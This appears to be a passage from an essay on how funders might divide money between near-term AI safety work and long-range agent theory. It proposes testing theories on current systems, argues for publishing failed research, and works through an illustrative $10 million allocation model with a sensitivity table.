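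Researchers can also choose examples that they can test on current AI systems, because even a good theory can mislead until someone tests it. In the early 1920s, the accepted explanation of how radio waves bend round the Earth implied that long waves were best for long distances. Regulators reserved the longer waves for commercial stations and left the short ones to amateurs, whose signals soon travelled farther. Scientists later explained that the upper atmosphere reflects short waves back to the ground.

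Researchers could test a simple form of Demski's question about when a self-modifying agent keeps its safety properties. They could tell an AI agent never to delete a certain log file, let it rewrite its own instructions 20 times, and check whether the rule survives. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of losing the rule, the rule would survive all 20 about 36% of the time. A useful theory would predict which kinds of agent keep the rule more often than that, and the theorist should write down the prediction before the test.

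Such a test might reveal more about one company's model than about agents in general. Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS, who favours such tests, warns that current systems are only stand-ins for the more powerful ones that worry people. Theorists should therefore explain why they expect a result to carry over to other systems.

Finally, researchers should publish their failures. Arrow's advice to start with many approaches and drop the worst works only if researchers can see one another's results. Most of the research MIRI began in 2017 was private, so outsiders couldn't help work out what went wrong. *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, which looks back at Nelson's other 1959 paper, argues that the results of basic research should generally be public, because nobody can predict which inventions they will make possible.

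A useful failure report could describe in two pages what the researchers tried, where the approach failed and which parts might still work. A funder could hold back the last payment until the researchers publish the report. It could also publish its own failures, as Coefficient Giving does when it says that its grants for genetic methods of fighting malaria have not yet saved any lives. The main drawback is that a report could help someone build dangerous AI, so researchers should ask an independent expert to check sensitive results before publishing them.

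### How to divide $10 million

Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between near-term safety work, which could produce results before the deadline, and long-range agent theory. The probabilities in this example are invented, except the chances that a theory arrives in time. Those come from the earlier model of a race with a deadline, which is also based on rough guesses.

The first $2 million of near-term work adds 4 percentage points to the chance of preventing a catastrophe. Each further $2 million adds a fifth less than the one before, so the next four add 3.2, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.6 points. The first $2 million for theory gives a 20% chance of producing a theory that eventually works. Each further $2 million adds half as much as the one before, because the field is small and soon runs out of people to hire.

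A theory helps only if it is ready in time. If the deadline is ten years away on average, the chance that the theory will be ready is 4.5%, so the first $2 million for theory adds 20% × 4.5%, or 0.9 percentage points. Even the last $2 million of near-term work adds more, so theory gets nothing. If the deadline is 30 years away on average, the first $2 million for theory adds 6.2 points and the second adds 3.1. Both add more than the fourth $2 million of near-term work, so theory gets $4 million.

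| Average time to the deadline | Other assumptions | Chance theory is in time | Points from the first $2 million for theory | Best amount for theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | 4.5% | 0.9 | $0 |
| 10 years | AI makes formal work five times faster | 14% | 2.8 | $2 million |
| 10 years | AI makes all theoretical work five times faster | 48% | 9.6 | $4 million |
| 10 or 30 years, equally likely | None | 18% | 3.6 | $2 million |
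| 10 or 30 years, equally likely | Theory is half as likely to work | 18% | 1.8 | $2 million |
| 10 or 30 years, equally likely | Theory is twice as likely to work | 18% | 7.2 | $4 million |
| 30 years | None | 31% | 6.2 | $4 million |

Changing either the deadline or the amount of help from AI can move theory's share from nothing to $4 million. Halving the odds that the theory works doesn't change its share in the middle case, and doubling them adds only $2 million. A funder with these beliefs would gain more from better forecasts of AI than from a more precise judgement of the theory, although better forecasts may be just as hard to get.

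The right split also depends on how much the funder values a theory that arrives after the deadline. Suppose the deadline is ten years away on average. If a late theory is worth nothing to the funder, theory should get no money. If it is worth 4% as much as one that arrives in time, theory should get $2 million, and at about 17% it should get $4 million. These figures ignore any wider benefits of the near-term work, which would favor giving theory less.

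If the deadline is distant, other people might do the same work later. If half the benefit would come without this grant, theory's share in the 30-year case falls from $4 million to $2 million.

Two million dollars would fund the small programme described above for a little over three years. A funder that settles on $4 million could therefore commit half now and decide on the rest at the first review, when it should also know more about how fast AI is improving.
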